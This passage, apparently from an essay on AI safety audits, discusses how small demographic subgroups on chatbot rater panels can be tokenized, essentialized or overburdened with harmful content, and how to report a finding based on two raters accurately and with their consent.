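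A majority vote can make a rater a token even if everyone treats her well, because it discards any objection only she raises. The company could truthfully advertise a diverse panel even though her distinctive judgments had no effect on the result. Reporting every objection raised by only one rater, with the reason, would at least let the developers see those judgments.

A result for a group can also encourage essentialism, the belief that the group's members share a fixed nature, depending on how it is worded. In a 2010 study, the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman gave people statements about invented animals, such as "lorches have purple feathers." People often accepted such a statement when far from all of the animals had the feature, but when they read it without any numbers, they assumed that nearly all of them did. "Black women find the system less safe"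 has the same form. A reader may take it to describe almost every Black woman, although the two Black women on the panel differed by 30 points, twice the gap between their average and the average for everyone else.

### The load on a few raters

Recruiting for diversity can also expose a few people to most of the harmful material. Suppose an auditor wants each of 10,000 replies rated by two Black women and two other raters. The panel's two Black women would each have to read all 10,000, while the other ten raters could read 2,000 each. If 2 percent of the replies contain a stereotype about disabled women, the Black disabled woman would see 200 of them and the white disabled woman about 40.

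Pranav and colleagues report a similar concern from their workshop on AI systems and queer people. Participants pointed out that queer workers who label hateful content spend their working day reading hatred of people like themselves, on top of the stigma they already face. They thought that material that seems minor on its own could add up to anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress. The workshop didn't measure these effects, but their reasoning applies to any panel that gives the most offensive replies to the people those replies insult.

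Despite these problems, there are good reasons to recruit members of very small groups. Without the Black disabled woman, the panel would report that raters called 20 percent of the replies unsafe, and readers would have no sign that anyone saw the chatbot differently. The auditor would still be making a claim about users in general, and that claim would depend even more on the judgments of white non-disabled people. Keeping her off the panel for her own protection would also deny her paid work without asking whether she wanted it.

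Alcoff's and Táíwò's arguments don't support exclusion either. Alcoff rejected a general retreat from speaking for others, and Táíwò complained partly that people who should be in the room are missing. Both arguments give an auditor reasons to recruit more widely and to claim less on behalf of the raters who take part.

Auditors can also reduce each rater's workload. Homan and colleagues suggest considering fewer items per rater and more raters per item when money is short. On the panel of twelve, halving each person's work from 100 replies to 50 would raise the standard error of the gap between Black women and everyone else only from 12.1 to 12.5 points. The auditor would lose some chances to find rare problems, but almost no information about the group. Raters should also know in advance what they may see, and be able to skip a reply or stop without losing pay.

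### Rewording a finding

Suppose the auditor writes, "Black women find the system less safe." The two Black women on the panel did call more of the replies unsafe, an average of 35 percent compared with 20 percent for the other ten raters. But the sentence goes well beyond this evidence, because it covers all Black women and the whole system, when only two Black women took part and they read only 100 replies. It also leaves out that one of the two rated the chatbot exactly as the other ten raters did.

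The first correction is to say who the raters were and what they did: "One of the panel's two Black women called 50 of 100 replies unsafe. The other called 20 unsafe, as did each of the other ten raters." This is more accurate than saying that the two women called an average of 35 percent of replies unsafe, a figure that matches neither of them.

The panel alone is not enough to estimate the uncertainty, because the other raters' totals were identical, which would make individual differences look like zero. If individuals vary by 15 points, as in the earlier calculations, the 95 percent interval for the 15-point gap runs from about −9 to 39 points. Black women in general might therefore object to somewhat fewer of these replies than other people do, or to many more. A permutation test gives a p-value of 1/6.

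The auditor then asks both women how they interpret the result. Suppose the first again points to the replies about carers, and can't say whether doctors treat her the same way because she is Black, disabled or a woman. The second noticed those replies too, but thought they were ordinary politeness. Neither wants the audit to present her answers as the view of Black women. The draft named race and gender, but the first woman's account begins with disability and doesn't separate it from the other two.

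With their permission, the auditor could publish this:

Two of the twelve raters were Black women. One, who is disabled, called 50 of the 100 replies unsafe. The other called 20 unsafe, as did each of the remaining ten raters. The first objected mainly to replies that told the user to let a carer decide, which reminded her of how doctors treat her. The second thought the same replies were polite. The two women's average was 15 points higher than everyone else's. If individuals vary about as much as in larger studies, the average for Black women in general could be anywhere from 9 points lower to 39 points higher than for other people. Two people are too few to show how Black women, or disabled women, judge this chatbot. Both women have read this paragraph and agreed to its publication.

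If the first woman did not want to be recognized, the auditor could leave out every rater's identity and individual total and write: "A rater objected to replies that told the user to let a carer decide. We are now testing how often the chatbot gives this advice, and to whom." Readers would not learn that the objection came from a Black disabled woman, but the developer would still know what to look for.
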